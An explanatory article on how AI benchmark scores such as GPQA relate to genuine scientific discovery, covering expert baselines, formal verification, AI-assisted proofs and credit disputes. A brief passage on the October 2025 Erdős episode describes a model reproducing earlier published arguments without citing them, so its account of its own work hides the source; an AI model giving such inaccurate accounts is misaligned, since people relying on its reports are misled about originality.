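# Graduate-Level AI and New Science: the Gap Between Them and the Thresholds at Which Usefulness Might Jump

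## What graduate-level work and new science mean

Graduate-level AI means AI systems that answer science questions about as well as people with postgraduate training in the subject. Nearly all of them are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing and are then trained further to work through problems step by step. Such a system can outscore people with doctorates on questions in physics, chemistry and biology and still have discovered nothing. Since 2023 people have argued over whether this gap is temporary or a sign that answering questions and making discoveries are separate abilities. Much of the disagreement comes from using the terms "graduate-level work" and "new science" loosely.

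The label "graduate-level" spread through GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023 and described as graduate-level. Laboratories soon turned the label into a claim about their products. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it compared the model line's results in physics, chemistry and biology with those of PhD students. By June 2026 Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, was complaining in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that developers had been telling the public for years that PhD-level AI was about to arrive, and that their story could change within a week.

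In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, said he did not think models were "there yet" on game-changing discoveries, according to an interview summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026). Within months a 23-year-old amateur, Liam Price, had used ChatGPT to settle a 60-year-old question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, as Nautilus reported. In September OpenAI announced a result on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model. Outside mathematics there are fewer results up to December 2026. Chemists have a synthesis method that AI systems proposed, biologists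 dispute an enzyme finding, and no new physical theory from an AI has won general acceptance.

### Benchmarks, agents and verifiers

A benchmark, such as GPQA, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself to finish a task, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment.

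A verifier is any procedure that tells a correct result from a wrong one. An exam needs only an answer key, while a drug candidate needs a laboratory experiment and later a clinical trial. The difficulty of checking probably explains more about where AI has produced results than any feature of the models. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate in mathematics or program search takes almost no effort, so systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Large numbers of bad ideas do harm when people, rather than machines, have to discard them, and Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a glut of unchecked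 hypotheses could hold science back. According to Sky News Arabia's *Will AI Achieve a Breakthrough in Physics?*, one researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together, which took hours, but checking the draft took weeks of human work.

The strictest verifier that takes little effort to run works on formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small piece of code, the kernel, tests the chain of inferences against basic logical axioms and rejects it if there is a gap. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. An AI model may produce nonsense at any point, but the kernel follows fixed rules, so the model's unreliability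 does not make the kernel's verdict unreliable.

Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and the kernel's approval alone would not have settled the matter. Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim at the top of a file. It cannot confirm that this claim is the famous problem, a limit that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out when it reported that the review might take weeks. It took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what the volunteers did:

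- Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools compared his theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

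The checkers worked on an inert export, where malicious code in the source files, had there been any, could not have reached them.

Once a proof assistant's kernel has checked a proof, nobody has much reason to doubt that the theorem is true. But the check doesn't establish whether someone had already proved the theorem, whether it matters, or whether any person understands it, and arguments about new science are mostly about those questions.

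### Graduate-level work

In graduate-level work, someone other than the solver has posed the question, methods for answering it exist but take postgraduate training to apply, and an expert can judge the answer, often because the expert already knows it.

Solving a hard problem isn't necessarily new science. Sky News Arabia reported that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. In some cases where the model and the experts disagreed, the experts rechecked their own solutions and found small mistakes. The problems were hard enough that even the people who wrote them made errors, but they were still graduate-level work. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, he said that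 interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

The phrase "PhD-level" blurs this distinction. Universities award the doctorate for an original contribution. A doctoral student typically begins with work that has all three marks and ends with work that lacks at least one of them. A system that scores as well as PhD holders on a set of questions has matched them on the earlier part of their training.

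Posing a question also takes a good deal of work. Someone had to decide that those 50 problems were worth solving and make each precise enough to have one answer. The physicist Suvrat Raju calls the ability to choose a question worth pursuing "scientific taste", and he thinks current models lack it.

### Degrees of new science

New science is a result, method, question or concept that is true or fruitful and that nobody had before, though novelty comes in degrees. The definition includes "fruitful" because questions and concepts are neither true nor false, and their value depends on what people get out of them.

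The modest end of new science is solving an open problem, which is a stated question to which no one has published an answer. As in graduate-level work, somebody has posed the problem and experts can judge the solution, but there is no assurance that existing methods are enough. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell where graduate-level work ends and new science begins. Generations of specialists have failed to solve some open problems, while others are open because no competent person has spent a week on them.

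A new method goes further because other people can reuse it. Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one let AI systems choose their own direction within organic synthesis. In 31 days they had a tested way to form carbon–carbon bonds by deleting a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Inc. Russia reports that most of the first 384 reactions did poorly until human chemists spotted incompatible starting materials and helped adjust the conditions. The team ended with 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

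A new question opens work for others, as Riemann's conjecture did in 1859. A new conceptual framework changes which questions make sense at all.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, grade discoveries in physics along similar lines, as new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They found AI examples for solutions and equations but put a question mark under frameworks. They warn that the grades don't rank importance. General relativity is a framework and the Schwarzschild metric is only one solution of its equations, yet that solution revealed black holes. The Riemann proof is also at the modest end of the scale, though it answers the best-known question in mathematics.

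Two older schemes help to place the degrees, though the fit is loose. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), called most research normal science. People work inside a paradigm, which is a shared body of theory, model solutions and standards, and solve puzzles that the paradigm gives them reason to think solvable. When enough results don't fit, a field may enter a crisis and replace its paradigm, which Kuhn called revolutionary science. Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), sorted creativity by what happens to the space of ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new places within an existing set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think what they could not think before.

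| Degree of novelty | Human example | Kuhn | Boden |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to a posed question | Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations, 1916 | Normal science | Mostly exploratory |
| New method | Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis | Usually normal science | Combinational or exploratory |
| New question | Riemann's conjecture, 1859 | Either | Exploratory, at times transformational |
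| New conceptual framework | General relativity; natural selection | Revolutionary science | Transformational |

Graduate-level tasks are the clearest examples of Kuhn's puzzles, because the person who sets the task knows that a solution exists. Sceptics tend to place AI's contributions low in Boden's scheme. The Berkeley statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy said in January 2026, in the interview that Slashdot summarised, that language models "mainly combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly". That may have been a fair description at the time, but it is weaker than it sounds as an argument about limits, because a combination can transform a field. Einstein built general relativity by combining a physical idea about falling bodies with a geometry that mathematicians had worked out decades earlier.

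Boden drew another distinction that matters more for AI, between ideas that are new to the mind that has them (P-creativity, for psychological) and ideas that are new in history (H-creativity). New science has to be historically new, but either kind of idea can show ability, as when a student rederives a known theorem unaided. It is hard to tell whether a language model has done this unaided, because few people know what was in its training data.

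### AlphaFold's structures

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had posed this problem long before, and they can check a prediction by measuring the real protein. Nobody had measured the structures of most proteins in AlphaFold's database, so by the definition above, each of the many millions of correct predictions for those proteins is new science of the most modest degree.

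AlphaFold itself was a new method, and people devised it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry likewise recognised the researchers behind the system, and Scientific American notes that the award was for scientific strides behind AI, "not for ones made by AI".

It is doubtful that AlphaFold reaches any higher. Shalyt and colleagues class it as accurate prediction without theory, closer to the ancient calendars that forecast eclipses without explaining gravity. Drawing on Kuhn, they argue that a paradigm can enter a crisis because evidence may contradict its explicit content, whereas engineers whose black-box predictor fails just optimise it again. They leave open what to call a predictor whose leap in accuracy had the practical effect of a revolution. The lack of a theory will matter to a physicist hoping to explain quantum gravity, though perhaps not much to a reader who cares about medicines.

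### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature.

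The solutions were correct, and a Lean kernel would have accepted formal versions of all of them. The claim failed the definition's other requirement, that nobody already has the result. The work still had value. Weil argued in January 2026 that sparing scientists a struggle with problems already solved is itself an acceleration, and finding a forgotten paper that uses different terminology takes real skill. But OpenAI's announcement had described skill in mathematics, not in searching the literature.

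The episode left a lasting difficulty for later claims. A model may reproduce an old argument from its training data without citing it, and neither the user nor the model's account of its work would reveal the source. For obscure problems, the only protection is a thorough literature search, which can still miss things. The risk is smaller for famous problems. Mathematicians have looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, more recently with a million-dollar prize on offer, so it is extremely unlikely that a published proof has been overlooked.

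### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has proposed a test designed to address this difficulty: train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This wording comes from the developers of a model called talkie, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If the model succeeded, the theory would be new to it but not to history, so the test would measure Boden's P-creativity while controlling what the model had read.

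Disguising the history instead does not seem to work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a modern open-weight model of 20 billion parameters had to pick the genuine reinterpretation of the evidence from two candidates, using three real episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. With the names left in, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. With every identifier renamed, it scored 48%, where guessing would give 50%. Relativity was the exception and the hardest to disguise. The model scored 100% on it throughout, because the algebra of the Lorentz factor is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. The experiment covered only one small model and five episodes, but it suggests that a model can succeed on a famous discovery just by recognizing it.

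The choice of cutoff year affects how hard the test is. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907 and returned to it in 1911. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a position paper that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and that formulating them was the hard part, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports. If Zahavy is right, a complete library of 1911 already contains some of what the model is being tested on. A 1905 cutoff would be much harder, since the model would have to find special relativity first.

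Several people have built models on old texts, mostly for other purposes:

- TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's hobby project, learned from 90 gigabytes of London publications of 1800–1875, and Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* found its output not consistently coherent.
- The makers of talkie, in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1931. Its library postdates general relativity, so it cannot sit Hassabis's test. The team asks related questions, such as whether it can learn to program from examples. The writer Robin Sloan reads the early results as "no, it can't, not really".
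- Michael Hla's models come closest. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens of English from before Einstein's papers of that year.

Hla also trained a version with a 1900 cutoff on contradictions. He gave the model evidence such as the photoelectric effect or radioactive decay, and it had to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain that evidence. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives a score of 0.58 on his physics evaluation and points to a later version as better. Hla already knew how physics had resolved these anomalies. He chose them, told the model in effect that something was wrong, and used reinforcement learning to reward progress, so the exercise was a posed question with an answer that could be judged. Einstein had no such hint about gravity. As Zahavy points out, experiment had confirmed Newton's theory with great precision,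 and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet.

None of these models is known to have arrived at general relativity, but so far that is weak evidence that they lack inventiveness. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about 375 times as many as GPT-1905 had. A model trained on so little text may fail because it has not read enough, and there may never be enough digitised old text to close the gap. An English-only collection also leaves out Einstein's papers, which he wrote in German.

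A strong result would raise the opposite worry, that modern knowledge had leaked into the training data, for example through a recent preface in a scanned book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable a description of each event is according to each model, and whether the model can recall the event when asked. Correct recall of an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. The measured improbability did begin to rise around the models' cutoff dates, as it should.

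NewsNowGR's *The Einstein Test in Artificial Intelligence*, a Greek repost, reports that Elon Musk objects to the test on other grounds. He thinks Einstein was so exceptional that passing would define superintelligence rather than human-level general intelligence. The objection seems right, within limits. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed this test too, and many of them did new science. Passing would show that a model can build a framework, but a model that fails could still make discoveries of any lesser degree.

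### Who made the discovery

Even if a result is true and new, experts may not agree that an AI discovered it. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) gives several reasons. Correct results are easy to produce, because anyone can chain a few known facts into one that nobody has bothered to state. Interesting results are harder, and researchers judge interest partly by beauty and by what is in fashion. Some experts will therefore call an AI's idea groundbreaking where others call it obvious, and outsiders will have no good way to tell who is right. AlphaFold and similar systems do not settle the matter, since a sceptic can describe them as very fast computers working on well-understood problems. According to the commentary, a conceptual idea that people could hear in words, understand and build on would be more conclusive.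 Credit is also hard to assign when a researcher has passed an idea back and forth through a model fifty times.

The commentary's author doubted in June 2025 that an indisputable case would come soon. Seventeen months later, the Riemann proof removed two of the grounds for doubt. A computer verified that the proof was correct, and the problem had been famous for over a century, so nobody could later call the answer uninteresting. The proof does badly on the demand for an idea that people can grasp, because no human yet fully understands it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted this in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026), where he called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

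The commentary has held up very well on the question of credit. Alpöge says he chose the approach, building on Stepanov's 1969 proof, and found a substitute for the one technique in it that does not work for whole numbers. Claude then supplied the crucial later steps and "far outpaced" him. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, says the rules date from a pre-AI era. The institute has not decided whether to pay.

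Where no verifier exists, all the earlier grounds for disagreement apply. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint with a new approach to quantum gravity, developed through long work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It may belong near the top of the scale of novelty. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) collects the reactions. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the perseverance, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt".

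Philosophers disagree about a more basic question, whether an AI system can be credited with a discovery at all. *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, by Duede and Friedman, describes a "cognitivist" view that only something with capacities such as reflective awareness or general understanding can make discoveries, which rules out AI systems however good their results. Duede and Friedman reject this view and tie discovery to success in dealing with gaps in knowledge, whatever goes on inside the discoverer. MIT Technology Review's *When Can We Say AI Made a Scientific Discovery?* (2026), written after Anthropic's enzyme claim, reports that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like the microscope. Critics quoted there reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, so it has no single author. For judging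 what AI can do, who gets the credit matters less than which steps the person supplied. If Alpöge's choice of approach was indispensable, the proof is evidence of what a mathematician can do with Claude, and it leaves open what Claude would have found alone.

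## What expert-level test scores measure

A model takes a benchmark without human help, so the score reflects its work alone. Interpreting the score is harder and depends mostly on an expert baseline, the score that a stated group of human experts reached on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Announcements that an AI system has outscored experts often leave out both the group and the conditions. Even for GPQA, the test that made "graduate-level" a label for AI, sources give several different numbers for the experts' score.

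### How GPQA works

Rein and colleagues paid people who held doctorates, or were working towards them, to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Every question then went through the same checks:

1. A second expert in the field answered it and commented on it, and the writer could revise it.
2. Another expert in the field answered the revised version.
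3. Three skilled people from outside the field tried it, with as much web searching as they liked. They spent more than half an hour per question on average, and large bonuses rewarded correct answers.

If two experts independently reach the writer's answer, the question probably has one right answer. Searching alone is probably not enough to answer it if educated outsiders fail with full web access, which is why the full title includes the phrase "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts agreed with the writer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

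An expert who disagrees with a question's writer may have found a bad question or answered a good one incorrectly. Rein's team read the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later described their own mistake. Counting those questions as sound adds about nine points (a quarter of 35) and gives 74%. That figure, which no group of people scored, estimates the share of questions with an answer that experts agree on.

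Laboratories mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To be included, a question had to have a correct answer from both experts, or from one if the other had made a demonstrable mistake. It also had to have a correct answer from no more than one of the three outsiders. The subset has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology.

This selection removes many faulty questions, but it also means the original experts' results are no longer a fair baseline, since Diamond includes questions largely because those experts answered them correctly. A fair baseline needs new people, and OpenAI recruited a group in 2024, all with PhDs. The usual expert figure of about 70% probably comes from that group, although *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *GPQA*, a page in the UK government's library of AI tests, both credit it to Rein's paper. The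 *GPQA* page gives the figure as 69.7%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports the 65% figure as a result on the Diamond questions, but Rein's team measured it on all the questions they had collected.

### From 39% to 96%

When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly better than non-experts who had web access. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 scored 77% on GPQA's Diamond subset, making it the first model to beat the recruited experts.

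o1's gain over GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, was uneven. Its score rose from 60% to 93% in physics, from 40% to 65% in chemistry, and from 62% to 69% in biology, where there were only 19 questions and a single answer changes the score by about five points. Most of the gain that lifted o1 above the experts' average came from physics. OpenAI wrote that o1 was better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve, but that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

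The company Vals AI ran later models through one procedure, which makes their scores easier to compare. These are from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 73% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |

By October 2026, the highest score at Artificial Analysis was GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The benchmark was by then saturated, meaning that top systems scored too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. In its final list, 17 models are within about three points, or six questions, of the top, and the Gemini model from February ranks above flagship models released months later.

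Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. In December 2025 the UK page recorded 65% for GPT-5.1, in a run that took two minutes for all 198 questions. Vals AI reports 87% for the same model, with an average of 85 seconds per question. The model most likely reasoned at length in the Vals AI test and barely at all in the UK one. Exaggeration by developers seems to be a smaller problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared developers' own GPQA figures with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely.

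Some of Diamond's questions probably contain errors. Rein puts the share with an objectively correct answer between 74% and 100%, and guesses it is near the top of that range. A model that scores above the true share must be reproducing some of the writers' mistakes, which is sometimes possible by reasoning about the options. For example, one physics question had faulty wording and a wrong coefficient in its official answer, but a physicist could still pick that answer by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions.

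*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) statistically flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed as suspicious. On these, weak models answer almost at random while strong ones converge on an option that the key marks as wrong. The key may be mistaken, or the strong models may have chosen a deliberately misleading option. The best models now miss about seven of the 198 questions, so a few wrong keys could account for much of the remaining error.

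### Above which experts?

GPQA's experts answered questions in their own field, so their 65% score describes how well a typical specialist does in that field. No individual took the whole test and got that score.

Suppose a test covers five fields equally, and each expert scores 80% in their own field and 30% in the other four. Each expert's overall score is then (80 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 40%. A model that scores 70% in every field beats each of these experts by 30 points overall, but trails the specialists by 10 points in their own fields. Suppose also that a few outstanding experts score 95% in their own field and 30% in the others.

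| Human comparison | Score over all five fields | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One typical expert | 40% | Above |
| One outstanding expert | 43% | Above |
| Panel of five typical experts, one per field | 80% | Below |
| Panel of five outstanding experts | 95% | Below |

All four rows are expert baselines, so the model can be above or below "expert level" depending on which row is used. On a broad test, being outstanding in one field adds only three points to an individual's total, so beating the best individual overall is hardly more impressive than beating a typical one. The gap between typical and outstanding experts matters much more within a single field.

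The right comparison for the model depends on the work. For a problem within one field, the sensible alternative is a specialist, who is right more often than the model (80% versus 70%). Some problems need a correct answer in each of two fields. If the two answers are independent, an expert who is right 80% of the time in one field and 30% in the other gets both right 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time, while the model, at 70% in each, gets both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A pair of specialists would manage 64%, but somebody has to find them and get them to work together. A model like this is most useful where that is difficult.

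The same arithmetic changes when AI can be said to have passed the experts on GPQA. A scientist who scored 65% in one of the three subjects and 34% in the other two would average 44% if the subjects counted equally. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o got 51% on the Diamond questions, which outsiders find harder than the rest. By this rough estimate, a model had already beaten the typical individual scientist across the whole test before o1 appeared. The later o1 model beat the average of OpenAI's recruits, who presumably answered in their own subjects, which is a stricter comparison. None of the usual GPQA figures shows how the best specialist in each field would score.

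### Harder tests

As models neared the top scores on older tests, researchers wrote harder ones. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from specialists around the world, covering mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The organisers keep a further set private to catch models that have memorised the public one. Early models did badly, and most gave wrong answers with high confidence. The gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was typically above 70 percentage points.

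The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely to be wrong. If that is right, Rein's reasoning about GPQA applies more strongly here, and a model that scored well above 70% on those questions would get part of its score by matching wrong answers.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that specialists wrote for the benchmark, with answers a program can check. Its four tiers run from advanced undergraduate material to research-level problems in Tier 4. Unlike collections of open problems, even Tier 4 contains only problems whose writers know the answers, so it is still graduate-level work by the definition in the previous section.

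Epoch AI audited the whole FrontierMath benchmark and published a corrected version in June 2026. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. Models had lost marks for correct answers or for failing at faulty problems, so anyone who used the old scores to judge how far models were from expert mathematics underestimated them.

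Errors on this scale are hard to find by reading, because few people are competent to check each question. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses models' answers to find them instead. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should usually do better than weak ones, within a calculable range. The method flags questions that fall outside this range for human experts to review. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. The share of all questions with such flaws is much smaller.

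### FrontierScience's two halves

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI split their benchmark to measure two kinds of ability. For the Olympiad half, 42 former medallists and coaches of national teams wrote new problems in the style of the international science olympiads. Each problem has a short answer, such as a number, formula or phrase, which makes grading simple.

For the Research half, 45 scientists wrote subproblems like those that come up during a research project, each meant to take someone with a PhD at least three to five hours. One is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye alters its electronic structure and reactivity, and how chemists can make the change. Each problem has a list of specific points that a good response should contain, worth ten marks in all, because there is no single answer to match. A response needs seven marks to count as a success.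 GPT-5 marks the responses, and the team found that models' judgements did not differ meaningfully from those of people using the same lists.

The team tested nine models without web access, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 77% on the 100 public Olympiad problems and 25% on the 60 public Research problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored one percentage point lower on the Olympiad problems, and the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research problems. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason raised its Olympiad score from 67.5% to 77% and its Research score from 18% to 25%.

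Part of the difference between 77% and 25% may come from the grading rather than from the distance between solving problems and doing research, since a response that earns six marks out of ten scores the same as one that earns none. The writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's models had handled well, which lowers those models' scores. Neither half has a human baseline. Wang and colleagues think that one would need specialists in each narrow topic, who might have to reach a consensus on each answer. Without a baseline, nobody knows whether a typical chemist would score 25% or 90% on the chemistry problems.

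The scores are also old, because they describe the models of late 2025 and OpenAI alone has released several generations since then. Even a perfect score on the Research half would leave much of research untested, as the team acknowledges, because every task starts from a question a scientist has already framed and none involves laboratory work.

### Do test scores predict success on research projects?

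*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions and on whole projects in the same areas of science. To build its Scientific Discovery Evaluation, specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke down research projects they cared about into 43 recurring tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. They then produced 1,125 questions about these tasks.

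Ten models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, but the best score from any model on the new questions was 75% in materials, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. These are averages, and scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 got 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule and 23% on reading NMR spectra. The best models from different companies also tended to fail on the same tasks and often chose the same wrong answer, so taking a vote among them would help less than one might hope.

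Song and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that discovery needs abilities that ordinary science questions do not test. The scores alone can't establish that, because harder questions produce lower scores whatever ability they test, and some of these tasks are close to impossible for human experts without software.

The project results are better evidence. In each of eight projects, a model proposed candidates, a computer simulation or calculation scored them, and the best ones went back to the model for another round. One project searched 1.37 million possible metal compounds for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 proposals. Models also beat a standard program at finding the equations behind a set of data, and did well at designing stable crystals.

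These results matched the question scores in some projects and contradicted them in others:

- No model was good at questions about the properties of metal compounds, yet three of them searched that space superbly.
- The top models were good at questions about single steps in chemical synthesis. When they had to plan complete routes to a molecule, they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions and did worse than older specialised programs. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did better than GPT-5.
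- DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than its rivals on the questions but came first or second in nearly every project where reasoning helped.

Song and colleagues suggest that a sense of which direction to search can make up for patchy knowledge. A simpler explanation for the metal search may be that the calculation after each round gave the model the information it lacked. The synthesis result is less surprising given how errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and errors are independent, it will get a six-step route entirely right only 38% of the time.

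GPT-5's 86% score on GPQA was not enough to predict which of these projects it would do well in. Most of the project comparisons involve only four models and one search method, so the study can't measure precisely how weak the relation between test scores and project performance is. All eight projects also had an automatic verifier and a goal chosen by people. Projects without these could depend on entirely different abilities.

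Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, tried to test for discovery with questions alone. Their benchmark, DBench-Bio, uses abstracts from leading biology journals published after a model's release, so the model can't have read them. The first set came from December 2025 and January 2026. A language model turns each abstract into a question, such as whether a certain protein regulates a certain cell trait, and an answer stating what the paper found. Leading models, including versions with search tools and agents, had a good grasp of established biology but did poorly on the new findings.

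The dates are a strength of DBench-Bio, because models may often have seen the answers to older tests. But each paper draws on experimental results that the model did not have. Many plausible mechanisms in biology turn out to be false, and a good biologist who had not seen the data would presumably miss many of these answers too. Poor scores on DBench-Bio may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict experimental results.

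### What a score can support

Psychologists have long asked whether a questionnaire measures the trait it is supposed to measure, a property they call construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks. Users care about a model's mathematical ability, and a high score on mathematics problems is only evidence of that ability, though researchers commonly treat the two as the same. The questions may have been in the model's training data, the answer key may be wrong, and rewording a question or changing the names in it can shift results sharply.

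On this view, a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond supports only the claim that the model picks the right option more often than typical specialists do when an expert has already framed the question and settled the answer. The claim that it could do a specialist's job needs evidence that people or models who score well on GPQA also do the job well. There is some reason to expect this of people, because someone who can answer hard chemistry questions has usually spent years in laboratories and learned much else there. A language model has had no such training, so the same score is weaker evidence about abilities the test leaves out. Test makers are sometimes more cautious than the people who quote them. "Humanity's Last Exam", for example, claims only that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions.

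Kearns finds that combining many benchmarks to average out their individual faults is harder than it looks. When psychologists see that people who do well on one test also do well on others, they infer a common ability behind the scores. The same method applied to language models mostly picks up model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore rise together even if the benchmarks measure different skills, so a strong correlation between GPQA and some test of research would be only weak evidence that research depends on what GPQA measures.

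Computer scientists, by contrast, predict scores from a model's size and assume the scores contain no measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where an AI model's size influences a few underlying abilities, which produce the scores with some error. It fitted the data better than the psychologists' method and predicted results on unfamiliar tasks better than the computer scientists' method. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and largely from a set of general reasoning tasks, so it is uncertain whether the same few abilities would explain how a system like GPT-6 Astra performs in science.

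## The distance between the average expert and the best

The expert baselines on tests such as GPQA describe typical specialists, who publish little. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of 1,325 physicists in a history of their subject. In both fields the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

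The law implies that papers are very unevenly distributed among authors. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the share of authors who publish exactly once is 6/π², or 61%. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors who write at least ten produce 45% of the total.

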